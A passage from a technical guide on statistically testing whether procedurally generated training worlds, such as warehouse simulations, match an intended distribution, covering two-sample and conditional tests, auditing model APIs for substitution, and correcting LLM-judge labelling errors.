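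Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, tested a far larger mismatch. They trained small language models to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. One collection was fictional. A program invented 1,000 people, linked them by family and friendship, and wrote an article about each from a template. The questions required following up to seven links. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same number of questions (about 55,000) with Wikipedia as the collection. Almost any two-sample test on the text would immediately distinguish the two environments.

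They scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. On three benchmarks that draw on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as the real training data, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30.8 before training, 52.2 after training in the fictional worlds and 56.7 after training on real data. The fictional worlds therefore provided about five sixths of the improvement. On newer benchmarks, the fictional worlds did better overall. These are the scores from one training run:

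| Newer benchmark | Fictional worlds | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 27.6 | 21.3 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 34.8 | 25.1 |

Much of the advantage comes from the benchmark with invented names, which is itself a fictional world. The real-data model scored 12.5 points lower when invented names replaced the real ones, probably because it had relied partly on remembered facts. The result on FRAMES is better evidence because that benchmark's questions are about real articles. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, but the Llama and Phi models still scored higher on the newer benchmarks when trained on real data.

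A much smaller change to the fictional worlds did harm the models. Kabra and colleagues kept the same articles but added conditions to many of the questions, such as a person's hobby. The models learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby was often enough to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and performed worse on real questions.

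In these studies, harm seems to depend on whether the generated worlds reward the behaviour the agent needs later. Searching for invented people requires the same steps as searching for real ones, while a maze where moss leads nowhere rewards a different strategy. A distance calculated on the text or layout doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Which kinds of change matter most

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide shifts according to what has changed. Four of their five categories can describe faults in a generated world:

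- the starting state, which includes the layout, the objects and any lighting that stays fixed
- the dynamics, such as how people walk or how a pallet slides
- the observation, such as the position of the camera
- the reward.

The fifth, policy implementation, covers changes in how the agent's own software runs, for example at lower numerical precision.

Agents using three learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) trained for 250 episodes in a gridworld with a target and ten obstacles. One component was then changed, and the agents kept learning for another 150 episodes. The table shows their success rate over the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs.

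| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Dynamics | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Observation | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Reward | 68% | 61% | 62% |

The most harmful change depended on the algorithm and the period measured. Changed dynamics left A2C and PPO with their lowest success rates, but DQN recovered from them almost completely and did worst after a change in the starting state. Averaged over all 150 episodes, however, the observation change was the worst for both DQN and A2C. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

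Published benchmarks that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed are no more conclusive. In one, a simulated running robot trained without noise lost 84% of its return when the researchers added noise to its observations. It lost 34% when they added noise with the same standard deviation to its actions, which counts as a change in dynamics. But equal standard deviations don't mean equally large shifts. Adding noise to the reward during training raised the later return by 18%, but that noise averaged zero, so it didn't change the goal. The reward change in the gridworld also kept the same target and obstacles, so neither experiment shows what happens if a generator rewards the robot for fetching the wrong box.

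Two changes to the same component can also have very different effects. Weather and road layout are both part of the starting state, but one driving agent scored about 8% higher than in training when the weather was slightly different and about 96% lower when the road layouts were new. The category of a fault is therefore a poor guide to its harm, so the designer has to measure the effect on an agent.

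### Measuring the effect with small agents

The most direct check is to train separate small agents on each sample and test them all on the same reference worlds. This compares agents trained on different samples, whereas the earlier method used the scores of a fixed panel of agents as features for comparing worlds.

1. Split the 200 reference worlds at random into 100 for training and 100 for testing.
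2. Train ten agents on the first 100 reference worlds and ten on 100 generated worlds, with the same learning algorithm, settings and amount of training. Each agent in a group gets a different random seed.
3. Test all 20 agents on the 100 held-out reference worlds.
4. Subtract the average return of the agents from the generated worlds from that of the agents from the reference worlds. A positive gap means that the generated worlds were worse for training.
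5. Calculate a confidence interval for the gap that allows for variation between both agents and test worlds. Compare it with the largest loss that the designer decided in advance to tolerate.

Equal numbers of training worlds keep the comparison fair, but the designer would normally train the final robot on many more generated worlds. A third group of agents should therefore train on as many generated worlds as is practical. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, the extra variety more than made up for a small shift, and the designer needs this third group to find out whether the same is true of the warehouses.

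The result will be imprecise with only 100 test worlds. Suppose the success rates of agents in the same group have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 20 points across worlds. The standard error of the gap is then about 2.4 points, so a 95% interval extends nearly 5 points in each direction. Agents trained with some methods vary much more. In Garcin and colleagues' five runs of domain randomisation, the share of held-out levels solved had a standard deviation of 26 points.

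An average can also hide a serious failure in a rare kind of world. If the agents trained in the generated worlds have never encountered a person in the dark, their success rate in dark warehouses with people might be 40% instead of 80%. These warehouses make up 10% of P, so the overall gap is only 4 points, which this test could easily miss. The designer should report the gap separately for each important kind of world and build extra test worlds of the rare kinds. The designer should also count collisions separately if the return doesn't penalise them heavily.

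To test whether a particular fault causes the gap, the designer can reproduce it in the reference worlds. For example, one group of agents could train on the original worlds and another on copies with the people removed from the dark warehouses. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) use a similar controlled comparison for agents that have finished training. They run two copies of each agent with the same random seed, introduce a shift for one copy halfway through, and compare how much the two copies' returns change, using ten seeds by default. In a deterministic simulator, the unshifted copy shows what would have happened without the shift. This comparison measures how well a trained agent copes with a fault, so the designer would still need to retrain agents to measure the fault's effect on learning.

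The small agents should resemble the final robot as closely as the budget allows, because a result from a different learning algorithm or model family may not carry over. DQN and PPO responded in opposite ways to the same change in dynamics, and the fictional worlds outperformed real data on the newer benchmarks for Qwen models but not for Llama or Phi.

If the two-sample test rejects but the whole confidence interval lies below the tolerable loss, overall and for each important kind of world, the designer has a good reason to use the generator anyway. If the interval includes both zero and an intolerable loss, the designer needs more agents or more test worlds to decide. If the agents show a clear loss although the two-sample test didn't reject, the test may have lacked power, or its features may have left out something the robot needs. The designer should then look for any missing feature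 in the worlds where the two groups of agents differ most.

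## When the intended distribution is a set of prompts

Most of the tests so far and the comparison of trained agents require reference worlds, but many designers have only a list of prompts. In the warehouse example, the list contains 500 written requests, such as "a cluttered warehouse at night with someone crossing the aisle".

From here on, x stands for a prompt and y for a world. A draw from the intended distribution then has two steps. The first picks a prompt with probability π(x), the prompt's weight. The second draws a world from P(y | x), the distribution of worlds that the designer wants for that prompt. The generator has its own distribution for the second step, Q(y | x), so the two distributions to compare are

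intended: π(x) P(y | x)

generated: π(x) Q(y | x)

A list of prompts determines at most the weights. If 150 of the 500 prompts specify night, 250 specify day and 100 don't mention the lighting, a generator that follows every instruction will set a third of its warehouses at night only if it does so for about one in six of those 100 prompts. The list doesn't specify whether the designer wants that.

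### What the prompts make testable

| Hypothesis | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| The generator receives prompts in the intended proportions | The list and a log of the prompts sent |
| Worlds fail to run equally often for every kind of prompt | A log of failures by prompt |
| The prompt has no influence on the world | Several generated worlds for each of several prompts |
| Two versions of the generator make the same worlds for each prompt | Worlds from both versions |
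| The generated worlds for each prompt follow P(y given x) | Reference worlds for each prompt |

For the third hypothesis, the designer can shuffle the prompts among the worlds and check whether worlds from the same prompt are more alike than worlds grouped by the shuffled prompts. A rejection shows that the prompt has some influence, but the test would also reject for a generator that made a daytime world whenever the prompt asked for night.

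The designer cares most about the last hypothesis. Ten reference worlds for each of the 500 prompts would mean building 5,000 worlds by hand. Checking each generated world against its prompt avoids this work but covers only the attributes the prompt mentions.

### Model Equality Testing

Customers of companies that sell access to language models have a similar problem. They send a prompt, get text back and can't see whether the company runs the model it advertises or a cheaper variant. One such variant is a quantised model, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. They collect prompts and answers from the company and from a copy of the original model, then apply MMD with a kernel that compares two answers only if they came from the same prompt:

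k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ℓ(y, y′) if x = x′, and 0 otherwise

Here ℓ scores how similar two answers are. Two independent draws both have prompt x with probability π(x)², so MMD² for the pairs is

sum over x of π(x)² × MMD²(P(· | x), Q(· | x))

With m equally likely prompts, the statistic is the average of the distances for each prompt, divided by m, which doesn't affect the test. Gao and colleagues describe the statistic as an average over prompts for any weights, but when the weights are unequal, squaring them gives common prompts more influence than they would have in an average.

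For ℓ, they count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). This Hamming kernel is not characteristic, because it compares only how often each token occurs at each position and so misses differences in how tokens combine. It still outperformed kernels that can detect more kinds of difference in most of their small-sample comparisons. For example, a kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise can't tell two samples apart if no answer occurs twice.

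The main experiments used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. The median hides large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermarked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
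| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

When the researchers compared these models with themselves, the test rejected in 4% to 6% of runs.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They accepted each model with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and flagged a service only if it differed significantly from both versions. This rule controls the false-alarm rate, since a genuine service matches at least one version, but it reduces the test's power. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services.

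### Comparing two versions of a generator

Gao and colleagues tested their method only on text and mentioned image generators as a possible next step, so applying it to worlds is an extension. The designer has to replace ℓ with a kernel on the features of worlds. The closest counterpart to the Hamming kernel counts the yes-or-no attributes on which two worlds agree.

Like the linear kernel, this kernel has a weakness with combinations. Without the prompts, it would miss the generator that never puts people in dark warehouses. It can detect the fault when given the prompts, because none of the worlds made for "at night with someone crossing the aisle" contains a person.

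If the designer makes a fixed number of worlds for each prompt, the permutation test has to shuffle the labels separately within each prompt. A world made for a night prompt and one made for a day prompt aren't exchangeable, even if P = Q.

The method is easiest to apply to two versions of the same generator, because the approved version can produce reference worlds for any prompt and nobody has to build them by hand. Gao and colleagues propose the same use for language models, with an earlier sample from a service as the reference. If the designer has approved several versions, they can extend Gao and colleagues' rule for two genuine models and flag a new version only if it differs from every approved one.

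Like any comparison against an approved version, this tests whether the generator has changed, not whether it does what the designer intended, so a new version with the same faults as the approved one will pass.

### Weak tests and noisy deployments

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried using the test to detect companies that secretly substitute cheaper models. Against 8-bit versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was often close to the 5% false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. This drop is expected because MMD² shrinks with the square of the substituted share, so substituting a fifth of the answers leaves 4% of its value under full substitution.

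The low power partly reflects how little the models differ. In the same study, 8-bit versions scored close to the originals on most benchmarks, although one small Llama model fell from 20% to 15% on mathematics problems. The result on mixtures is more worrying for generated worlds, because a generator that goes wrong on a few prompts produces this kind of mixture.

Cai and colleagues also object that MMD can be large between two deployments of the same model, even with a reputable company such as Together.ai, because companies run models with different software. Together's services still passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests, so a noticeable distance doesn't always lead to a rejection. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, measured the effect directly by running the same three models on two types of graphics processor. The MMD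 test, at a nominal 5% level, rejected in 8% to 14% of runs. For one commercial service it rejected every time, mainly because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

A shift of one frame between two video recordings could have the same effect on a comparison of worlds. The designer can allow for such differences by measuring a baseline:

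1. Install the approved version on two machines that differ in ways the designer considers harmless, such as the processor or the video software.
2. Make worlds on both machines from the same prompts and compute the test statistic.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh worlds, and use the 95th percentile of the results as the threshold for new versions.

The test then raises an alarm about 5% of the time when a deployment differs from the approved one only as much as the two machines differ from each other. Drug makers use production lots for the same purpose when they set an equivalence margin.

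A generous baseline can make the test useless, however. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold high enough to cover 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running a model, including different sampling temperatures (which control how random the answers are) and penalties for repetition. With 200 requests, Model Equality Testing never detected a company that substituted another model in 10% of its answers. The test had only two answers per prompt in that comparison, but in a separate check with ten per prompt it also failed to detect substitution rates of up to 25%. The paper's own test detected 10% substitution in 33% of runs for one model and 89% for another, but it needs the probability that the advertised model assigns to each token, and a generator of worlds may not provide anything comparable. The designer should therefore include in the baseline only differences that would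 be acceptable in training.

### Twenty prompts with ten worlds each

Suppose the designer picks 20 prompts and, for each one, makes ten worlds with the approved version of the generator and ten with a new version, so each version produces 200 worlds. A judge model labels 20 yes-or-no attributes in every world. Each prompt specifies two of them, and the approved version always gets these right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the other 18 attributes are independent and each is present in half of the worlds.

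Only two of the 20 prompts ask for a person, both in a dark warehouse. The new version always leaves that person out but is otherwise unchanged. With the kernel that counts matching attributes, MMD² is 2 for each of these two prompts and 0 for the other 18, so its average over the prompts is 0.2. Chance differences in the unspecified attributes give the estimated average a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the fault is hard to distinguish from noise.

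The designer has several ways to test the same 400 worlds. These are rough calculations of how often each would detect the fault, with a Bonferroni correction that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%:

| Comparison | Number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share of each attribute, ignoring the prompts | 20 | about 15% |
| Average MMD² over the prompts | 1 | about 40% |
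| MMD² for each prompt | 20 | about 50% |
| Share of each attribute for each prompt | 400 | 100% |

Testing MMD² for each prompt removes the noise from the other 19 prompts, but the 18 unspecified attributes and the stricter cut-off still hide much of the fault. Testing each attribute for each prompt also removes the noise from the unspecified attributes. The approved version puts a person in ten worlds out of ten and the new version in none. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for this difference. That is below the cut-off of 0.000125 for 400 tests, so the designer finds the fault and both prompts that cause it.

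Ten worlds per prompt are enough only for a fault this severe. If the new version left the person out half of the time, the 400 tests would have about a 2% chance of detecting it. To plan for such faults, the designer could sort the 20 prompts into five kinds of request beforehand. The two prompts for a person in the dark would then form one group with 20 worlds from each version, and the number of tests would fall from 400 to 100. This would raise the chance of detecting the milder fault to about 60%. The designer could also make many fresh worlds for the prompts that look worst in the first round and test only those.

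### Prompts too varied to repeat

Users rarely send the same request twice, so a designer may prefer to test all 500 prompts, with one world per prompt from each version. The same-prompt kernel then fails, because no two worlds from the same version share a prompt.

*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) recommends ordinary MMD on pairs of prompt and world if both sides have the same distribution of prompts. The kernel multiplies the similarity of the two prompts by the similarity of the two worlds, so worlds for "a dim storage hall" and "a warehouse at night" can be compared, but with less weight than worlds made for the same prompt. If both versions receive exactly the same prompts, the designer can set the threshold by randomly swapping the two versions' worlds within each prompt.

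The paper also describes a family of distances that differ in how much they emphasise common prompts. With a kernel that matches prompts exactly, the formula for this family becomes

sum over x of π(x)^s × MMD²(P(· | x), Q(· | x))

With s = 2, this is the statistic of Model Equality Testing. With s = 1, it is a true average weighted by π, and with s = 0 every prompt counts equally. If one request makes up 10% of the prompts and another 1%, the same fault counts 100 times as much in the common request with s = 2, ten times as much with s = 1 and the same with s = 0. A designer who worries about rare but dangerous requests should choose a low value of s, although Moskvichev and colleagues need stronger assumptions to estimate the distance with s = 0 when prompts don't repeat.

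*A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2024) estimates the distance with s = 1 from one output per source for each input. The method compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours. For two neighbouring prompts, it adds the similarity of the approved version's two worlds to that of the new version's two worlds, then subtracts the two similarities between worlds from different versions and different prompts. The average over all neighbouring pairs is close to zero if the versions agree. In one application, the paper tests whether a fast emulator reproduces a slow scientific simulator, which is close to comparing two generators.

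The test by Chatterjee and colleagues can also control the false alarm rate exactly in small samples if one source can produce more outputs for the same inputs. To set the threshold, the designer would replace the new version's worlds with fresh ones from the approved version, recompute the statistic, and repeat.

Zhu and colleagues draw only one answer per prompt from the model under test, but 100 from the reference model. They score each answer by how unusual its tokens are and rank the tested answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly, as in the conformal classifier test. When the tested service replaced one model with its 4-bit version in a varying share of answers, the method's power averaged 39% across all shares, compared with 21% for MMD on the same number of requests. Testing worlds this way would require 100 worlds from the approved version for every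 prompt and a score sensitive to the fault.

### When the two sides have different prompts

The designer can't always use the same prompts for the reference and generated worlds. Suppose the 200 reference worlds were built for last year's requests and the generated worlds for this year's. An ordinary two-sample test on the worlds, or on pairs of prompt and world, may reject only because the requests have changed. The designer wants to know whether the worlds have the same distribution given the same prompt, P(y | x) = Q(y | x), which is a conditional two-sample problem.

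Lee, Cha and Kim (2026; first published in 2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that this problem has no general solution when x is continuous. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for all distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis, its power is at most 5% against every alternative. Because no value of x occurs twice, any difference between the two samples could arise from the worlds depending on minute details of the prompt. Written prompts are discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but a designer whose prompts never repeat faces much the same difficulty.

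The theorem is no obstacle if both sides are known to have the same distribution of prompts, because a difference between the pairs can then come only from the worlds. Otherwise the designer has to make an assumption, for example that similar prompts lead to similar worlds. Lee and colleagues offer two frameworks that use such assumptions.

The first turns the problem into a test of conditional independence. The designer pools the worlds, labels each as reference or generated, and tests whether the label and the world are independent given the prompt. Any existing test of conditional independence will work if its assumptions hold. These tests require the number of worlds with each label to be random, but the designer has fixed both numbers at 200. The framework therefore draws random group sizes and discards the surplus worlds. With the paper's adjustment parameter set to 5%, it discards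 about a fifth of all the worlds.

The second framework reweights one sample so that its prompts match the other's. If 30% of the reference prompts specify night but only 10% of the generator's do, each generated world from a night prompt gets a weight of 3 and each of the others gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The designer can then apply MMD or a classifier test to the weighted pairs. With varied prompts, the designer has to estimate the density ratio to get the weights, and Lee and colleagues recommend using separate data for this. The test becomes unreliable if some kinds of prompt are much rarer in one sample, because a few worlds then have very large weights.

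Both frameworks give one result for the whole set of prompts. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that identifies the prompts at which the two sides differ. For each side, the test uses kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth functions, to predict the average features of a world from its prompt. It flags a prompt if the two predictions are further apart than their error bounds allow. These bounds hold for all prompts at once, so the designer doesn't need a further correction for testing many of them. They also hold for finite samples and can remain valid as new worlds arrive.

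These guarantees require a limit on how sharply the average features can change from one prompt to the next. Nobody knows this limit for a real generator, and the theoretical bounds tend to be too cautious for the test to detect much. In practice, Massiani and colleagues therefore set the thresholds with a bootstrap they describe as heuristic, so the finite-sample guarantee doesn't apply to that version.

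Prompts and worlds both take many numbers to describe, and *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) reports that conditional tests struggle most with such data. A recent approach is to train a generative model on each sample and compare the two models' outputs for the same inputs. In simulations, *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) found that such a test controlled false alarms accurately and had competitive power, particularly when the inputs were high-dimensional or were embeddings. The warehouse designer would need to train a model only for the reference side, since the generator can already produce worlds for any prompt. But 200 reference worlds are very few for learning how a warehouse should depend on its description, so running this year's generator on last year's prompts would probably work better.

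## Checking a prose description claim by claim

A list of prompts at least specifies how often each request occurs, but the warehouse designer may have only the original sentence, "cluttered warehouses, about a third of them at night, sometimes with people walking through". The designer can still test the generator against each claim in it.

### One sentence, many distributions

The sentence describes the set of distributions in which nearly all worlds are cluttered warehouses, about a third are at night, and some contain people. It limits the share of night worlds much more tightly than the share with people. It doesn't specify how lighting depends on layout, so every dark warehouse could have one aisle and every bright warehouse could have ten.

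A description that gives only the share of worlds with each feature also leaves open how often the features occur together. If a third of the worlds are at night and 30% contain a person, the share with both can be anything from 0% to 30%. A generator that never puts people in dark warehouses therefore fits the description just as well as the distribution the designer had in mind. Checking the description can't distinguish the two, but a two-sample test could, given reference worlds.

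The null hypothesis is now that Q lies in this set, instead of Q = P. A rejection means at least one claim is false, while a pass means only that the sample didn't contradict any stated claim.

People who work with generated text have trouble saying what they want from a distribution. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The researchers often talked about the distribution or diversity of a model's outputs, but they had no shared way of measuring either. Most judged by reading outputs, and they needed anywhere from a handful to hundreds. One had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar. A designer who writes "cluttered warehouses" also hasn't decided whether warehouses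 that share some features and differ in others count as similar.

### From the sentence to ranges

The check has five steps:

1. Split the description into separate claims, by hand or with a language model.
2. Turn each claim into an attribute that a single world either has or lacks, and a range for the share of worlds that should have it.
3. Have the designer confirm the attributes and ranges before anyone looks at the generated worlds.
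4. Have a judge model label the attributes in a sample of generated worlds.
5. Estimate each share, correct it for the judge's errors, and compare its confidence interval with the range.

For the warehouses, the designer might confirm these ranges:

| Words | Attribute of one world | Share of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| "warehouses" | The building is a warehouse | at least 98% |
| "cluttered" | At least three loose objects stand in the aisles | at least 90% |
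| "about a third of them at night" | No daylight comes in | 28% to 38% |
| "sometimes with people walking through" | At least one person walks during the recording | 5% to 50% |

Only the designer can supply most of this information. It is unclear from the sentence how many loose objects count as clutter, or whether "sometimes" refers to all the warehouses or only to those at night.

Tam, Pun and colleagues (2025) wrote similar claims for 500 room descriptions in *SceneEval*. Each claim combines a quantifier, a number, an object and sometimes an attribute or a spatial relationship, so "two chairs" becomes "exactly two chairs" and "chairs" becomes "more than one chair". They wrote 100 descriptions by hand and had o4-mini, a 2025 language model, draft the other 400 along with their claims. The model left out some claims and carried others over from earlier descriptions, and most of its drafts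 needed at least one correction. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the designer can still confirm four claims in a few minutes.

Each of their claims concerns a single scene, so none is about a proportion of scenes, as "about a third of them" is. They do cover expectations that the warehouse sentence leaves out. People expect objects to rest on something, not pass through each other, and leave room to walk, but they rarely write this down. The designer can add such expectations to the list of claims, and a program can check many of them from the geometry.

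The last step has three possible verdicts. If the confidence interval lies entirely outside the range, the sample contradicts the claim. If it lies entirely inside, the sample supports the claim, much as in an equivalence test. If it lies partly inside and partly outside, the claim is unresolved.

If four true claims are each checked with a 95% interval, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 10%. A Bonferroni correction can reduce it to 5%. Declaring that the sample supports all four claims needs no correction. If one claim is false, we would wrongly declare support only if its interval fell inside the claimed range, and the chance of that is at most about 2.5%, however many other claims there are.

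### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge labels 40% of 200 generated worlds as night. Its sensitivity, the share of night worlds that it labels as night, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of day worlds that it labels as day, is 0.95. If the true night share is s, then

labelled share = sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)

The first term counts the night worlds that the judge recognises and the second counts the day worlds that it mistakes for night. Solving for s gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

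s = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here s = (0.40 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or about 41%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

A judge's false positives and false negatives don't cancel out for rare attributes. If a generator never produces people and the judge has a specificity of 0.95, the judge will report people in about 5% of the worlds. That is the bottom of the range for "sometimes", so a generator that ignores the request could pass. The corrected share is (0.05 + 0.95 − 1) / (sensitivity + 0.95 − 1), which is zero.

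Correcting the share also widens its confidence interval. With 200 worlds, the labelled share has a standard error of 3.5 points, and dividing by 0.85 makes it 4.1. This still treats the judge's error rates as known, whereas the designer has to estimate them from worlds that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty:

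variance of s = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − s)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + s² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here r is the labelled share, n is the number of worlds that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of day and night worlds that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose people label 100 further worlds from the generator and find 40 at night and 60 by day. The judge agrees on 36 of the 40 and 57 of the 60, which gives the sensitivity and specificity above. The standard error is about 5.1 points.

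Adding machine labels narrows the interval only up to a point. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and specificity 0.968. Pairs from the same paper aren't independent, so the study repeatedly resampled whole papers to get confidence intervals for 65,704 pairs. It also redrew the two error rates. A designer whose worlds share base scenes could resample whole scenes in the same way.

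### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator's standard error of 5.1 points is disappointing, because the 100 human labels alone would give 4.9 points. The estimator uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors, and doesn't use their count of night worlds, which was 40 out of 100.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine's average on the large sample and subtract its average error on the small one:

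estimate = judge's share on the 200 worlds − (judge's share on the 100 worlds − people's share on the 100 worlds)

The judge labelled 36 + 3 = 39 of the 100 worlds as night and people labelled 40, so the estimate is 40% − (39% − 40%) = 41%. This needs no model of the judge's mistakes. If the 100 worlds are a random sample from the same generator, the judge's average error is the same on both samples apart from chance, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

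With a very bad judge, the interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this, at least in large samples, with a weight λ on the machine labels:

estimate = people's share on the 100 worlds + λ × (judge's share on the 200 worlds − judge's share on the 100 worlds)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The method chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.57 here. These are the approximate standard errors, in percentage points, with 100 human labels:

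| Method | 200 machine labels | 5,000 machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The ranking of the last three holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels the version with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

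The designer's range for the night share was 28% to 38%. With 200 machine labels and the best λ, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 48%, so the claim is unresolved. With 5,000 machine labels, the interval runs from about 36% to 46% and still overlaps the designer's range. Past a certain point, only more human labels can resolve the claim. If people labelled 400 worlds instead of 100 and the estimate stayed at 41%, the interval would start just above 38% and the sample would contradict the claim.

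### When the error rates change

The two corrections rest on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs the human-labelled worlds to be a random sample from the generator under test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator still works when the labelled set has a different share of night worlds from the generator's output, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. A designer could therefore measure sensitivity and specificity once, on a set with equal numbers of night and day worlds, and reuse them for every generator.

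Reusing the judge's old error rates is risky. Suppose a new generator lights its night warehouses with bright moonlight through the roof, and the judge classifies only 70% of them as night. If the true night share is 41%, the judge will label about 32% of the worlds as night. Correcting this with the old sensitivity of 0.90 gives 31%, well inside the designer's range. People labelling a random sample of the new worlds would have recognised the moonlit ones as night.

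Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found changes at least this large when models judged other models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by the correction's denominator, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses at random, 1 for a perfect judge, and 0.85 for the warehouse judge. On biology questions, a single judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by J, so a weaker judge produces a larger error. In one comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. In a simulation where J differed by 0.3 between the models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

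The judge's error rate can also vary among worlds from the same generator. People are harder to see in the dark, so the judge may miss half of them in dark worlds and almost none in bright ones. A generator that places people correctly would then seem to put too few of them in dark warehouses. A designer who adds a claim about people in dark warehouses should measure the judge's errors separately for dark and bright worlds.

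### How accurate the judges are

Recent vision-language models agree with people on most simple questions about single images. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 100 images. They agreed on 98% of judgements about whether the image showed the right subject and 94.5% about whether it met detailed requirements for the context. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a judge and people agreed on whether an unwanted concept was absent for 91% of 120 images.

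Agreement percentages like these can make a judge look more accurate than it is. If people call 95% of the warehouses cluttered, a judge that always answers "cluttered" agrees with them 95% of the time, although its specificity is zero. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always answers "cluttered". Neither percent agreement nor kappa can replace sensitivity and specificity in the correction.

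The choice of judge matters a lot. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four open models on 2,400 expert-labelled images, and their kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. Older automatic checkers can also be too weak to judge newer generators. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 images that the checker from GenEval, an established image benchmark, had rejected. Two judges that disagree this often can't both have low error rates, but people would have to label some of those images to establish which judge was right.

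Many of these judges work from a checklist, which splits a prompt into separate requirements just as the designer splits a description into claims. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a checklist for each of 500 prompts and images, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. Agreement was strongest when the typical fault was a missing object or attribute, and weaker when the score depended on text in the image or fine details of layout. Questions about lighting and people are closer to checking for an object or attribute, while "is there a free path to the box?" is closer to checking details of layout.

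#### Three-dimensional scenes

Judges do much worse on whole scenes. Kang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Apples on the Table?*, collected 130 detailed descriptions of indoor spaces, with 1,250 requirements between them. For each description they built one scene that satisfied it and one that violated it, then compared several judges with human labels:

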